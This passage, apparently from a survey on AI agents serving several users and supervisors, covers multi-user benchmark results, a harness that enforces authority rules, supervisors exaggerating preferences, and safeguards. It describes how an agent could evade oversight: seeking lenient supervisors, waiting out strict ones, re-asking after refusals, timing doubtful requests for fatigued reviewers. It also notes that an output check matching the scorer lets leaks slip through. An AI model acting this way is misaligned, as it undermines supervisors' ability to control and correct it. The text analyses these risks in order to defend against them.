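| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.1 | 86% | 62% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 59.1 | 64% | 50% |

Conflict may not explain the whole drop, because the two sets contain different tasks. To check, Yang and colleagues gave four models the highest-ranking users' requests one at a time, without the competing requests. Accuracy rose by 11.0 points for Qwen3 30B and 5.8 for GPT-4o mini, hardly changed for GPT-5.2, and fell by 7.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

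They also tested whether models follow the stated authority or assume that senior people outrank junior ones. In this version, an intern or another junior employee usually had the highest authority, and the prompt explained that authority came from responsibility for the task. Three of the four models did about as well as before, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 6.7 points lower. An organization that divides responsibilities by task would need to test whether its model follows the stated authority.

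Arranging meetings was the hardest task. It is also the closest to the case of Dora, Ed and Fay, because all the required participants counted equally. The best model, GLM-5.3, found a valid time in 80.1% of cases. Llama 3 70B once announced a consensus on a time that one participant had just called impossible. When a single organizer who knew everyone's calendar spoke for the group, success rose by 15 to 32 points in the four models tested. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in keeping track of several people.

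Another task required the agent to keep a secret from unauthorized users. Claude Sonnet 5 protected the secret 99.7% of the time in the first round of conversation, but 91.1% of the time by the tenth. GPT-5.6 Sol protected it 99.9% of the time, but gave authorized users what they were entitled to only 60.4% of the time.

Yang and colleagues test whether an agent obeys a rule for resolving conflicts, not whether the rule is a good one. They stress that they are not recommending the ranking of authority used in their tests. They argue that in real use, authority should come from an explicit policy that people can audit, and that users should be able to contest the agent's decisions.

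### Enforcing the rule outside the model

In June 2026, Fan, Nie and Dai (2026), in *Harness-MU*, proposed taking such rules out of the model's hands. Their system surrounds the language model with four components:

1. A program records each user's authority and permissions before the conversation starts.
2. A planning step, which uses a language model, tells the agent how to treat each user. It must follow the highest-ranking user and may serve others only where their requests are compatible.
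3. A separate copy of the model answers each user without seeing the others' conversations.
4. A program checks every answer. It blocks secrets and sends back answers that break an instruction.

They used the tests from Yang and colleagues with four models. The table shows how accurately each one carried out the highest-ranking users' instructions when instructions conflicted:

| Model | Original system | Harness-MU before the final check | Harness-MU after it |
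|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 87.0% | 92.6% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 85.1% | 89.6% | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58.1% | 89.3% | 92.3% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 30.9% | 71.6% | 78.1% |

The middle column is the better evidence. The final check uses the same tests as the scoring program, so the model can see from it which mistakes would lower its score. Even without that check, planning and separate conversations produced large gains for the two weaker models.

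The privacy results should be read with the same caution. Harness-MU prevented every leak with all four models, but the score counts a leak only if an answer contains certain strings, and the final check blocks exactly those strings. An agent could spell out a secret code in words, and neither the score nor the check would detect it. Blocking answers can't explain why the share of authorized users who got what they asked for also rose, from 59.7% to 98.9% with DeepSeek and from 25.7% to 58.9% with GPT-4.1 nano.

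Fan and colleagues make a good case for setting permissions in ordinary code, where users can't change them by persuasion. But someone still has to rank the people involved, and the system doesn't determine what to do when two people of equal rank want opposite things.

### Why supervisors may exaggerate

People who know how an agent combines their answers can try to influence the result by exaggerating. Suppose the robot averages their scores. Ed prefers plan B, which loses to A if he answers honestly. If he changes his scores from 4, 5 and 3 to 0, 10 and 3, B wins with an average of 5.3. Dora and Fay can do the same. If all three give their favorite 10 and everything else 0, the plans tie, and the scores no longer show how strongly people feel.

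The worst-case rule rewards a different lie. If Dora claims that plan C is intolerable and scores it 0, plan B has the best worst case, and she gets a plan worth 5 instead of 3.

A majority vote between two options, such as whether or not to open a door, gives supervisors no reason to lie, because voting against your own preference can only hurt you. With three plans, Dora can create a cycle by pretending to prefer C to B, so that C beats B, B beats A, and A beats C. If the robot then chooses at random, her expected score is 6, compared with 5 if she votes honestly.

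Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study the same problem in AI training in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In one of their examples, two annotators each care about a different feature. Option a is worth 0.5 to both, and option b is worth 0.75 to the first and nothing to the second. A system that maximizes total value chooses option a. But if the first annotator pretends to dislike the feature that the second one values, the system chooses option b, and the true total falls from 1 to 0.75.

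A method is strategyproof if no annotator can gain by misreporting their preferences. Without further assumptions, any strategyproof method for k annotators can provably produce a result k times worse than the best one. In the worst case, such a method either follows one fixed person or considers only two fixed options.

Using the median of supervisors' requests instead of the average can reduce the effect of exaggeration. Suppose three supervisors want weight limits of 20, 30 and 40 kilograms for the doors that the robot may open. The average and the median are both 30. If the third supervisor asks for 100 instead of 40, the average rises to 50, but the median stays at 30. Kleine Buening and colleagues apply this idea to reward models by taking the median of people's weights for each feature. With enough data, people have little to gain from lying, and the method's results approach the best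 possible average across people as their number grows. But the method assumes that the system can adjust every feature independently, which a robot often can't do, for example when the only faster route is also noisier.

Following a randomly chosen person is another strategyproof method, since nobody gains by misstating their favorite. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this method can produce very bad outcomes when a few people feel strongly and most people weakly prefer the opposite. But the loss was limited in their four sets of real choices, which included kidney allocation, food donations and car-crash dilemmas.

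These results concern what people could gain by misreporting, not how often they do it. The risk of misreporting is probably small for paid annotators who never use the system, and larger for colleagues who share a robot every day and can see how it responds to their scores.

### Why an agent may favor lenient supervisors

Agents can have an incentive problem too. If a robot can choose whom to ask, minimizing expected cost favors the supervisor most likely to approve, because refusals add to that cost. This follows from defining competence as the level of autonomy with the lowest expected cost, given the supervisor's feedback profile, but no study described here has observed it.

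This is harmless if the lenient supervisor is right. But Ada, from the earlier example, approves requests even at glass doors because she underrates the risk. If the robot's model leaves out damage, asking her at a glass door appears to be 7 better than leaving the door to a person, but it is 8 worse once damage is counted.

The robot could exploit differences between supervisors without intending to deceive anyone, just by minimizing the costs it knows about. When the strict supervisor is on duty, it could wait for the lenient one. This would lower its expected cost from 10 to 3.9, so waiting is worthwhile if the delay costs less than 6.1. It could also take a refused request to someone else. If ten strict supervisors each approve 10% of requests independently, asking them in turn will produce at least one approval 65% of the time.

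People can grow less careful after many prompts, as the Claude Code testers did. An agent that included fatigue in its feedback profile could also learn to save its most doubtful requests for the end of a long session.

Including a penalty for damage when building the model would help, but only with the kinds of harm the designer has thought of, and supervisors are there partly to catch harms the designer has missed.

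### Safeguards

The most direct safeguard is to assign supervisors independently of the agent, for example by rota or random draw. The agent also shouldn't be able to postpone a request until the next shift. If one supervisor refuses an action, the refusal should still apply when another is on duty, until something relevant changes. Independent assignment loses some of the efficiency of letting the agent choose whom to ask. A separate scheduler can recover part of it by matching requests to supervisors' expertise and availability, as long as it doesn't use their predicted approval.

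The robot should use a supervisor's profile to predict approval, never as a substitute for it. If a supervisor approves 99% of requests to open a certain kind of door, the robot can plan its route assuming approval, but it still has to ask when it gets there, unless the supervisor has explicitly allowed it to work unwatched. If it didn't ask at 1,000 such doors, it would open about ten that the supervisor would have refused, probably including the most unusual ones.

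When two supervisors who are both entitled to decide disagree, the agent should take the option that is easier to reverse, which usually means leaving the door closed, and pass both answers to someone who can settle the matter. This works only if disagreements are fairly rare. The lenient and the strict supervisor would disagree about 82% of requests, and a manager who had to settle each one would save little work compared with handling every request directly. In that case, the manager should set a common rule for both supervisors to follow.

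The agent shouldn't decide when to escalate. Escalation takes time and may end in a refusal, so an agent that plans to avoid both has a reason to ask only one supervisor and never discover a disagreement. A program outside the agent could send a random 5% of the agent's requests to a second supervisor, who wouldn't see the first answer.
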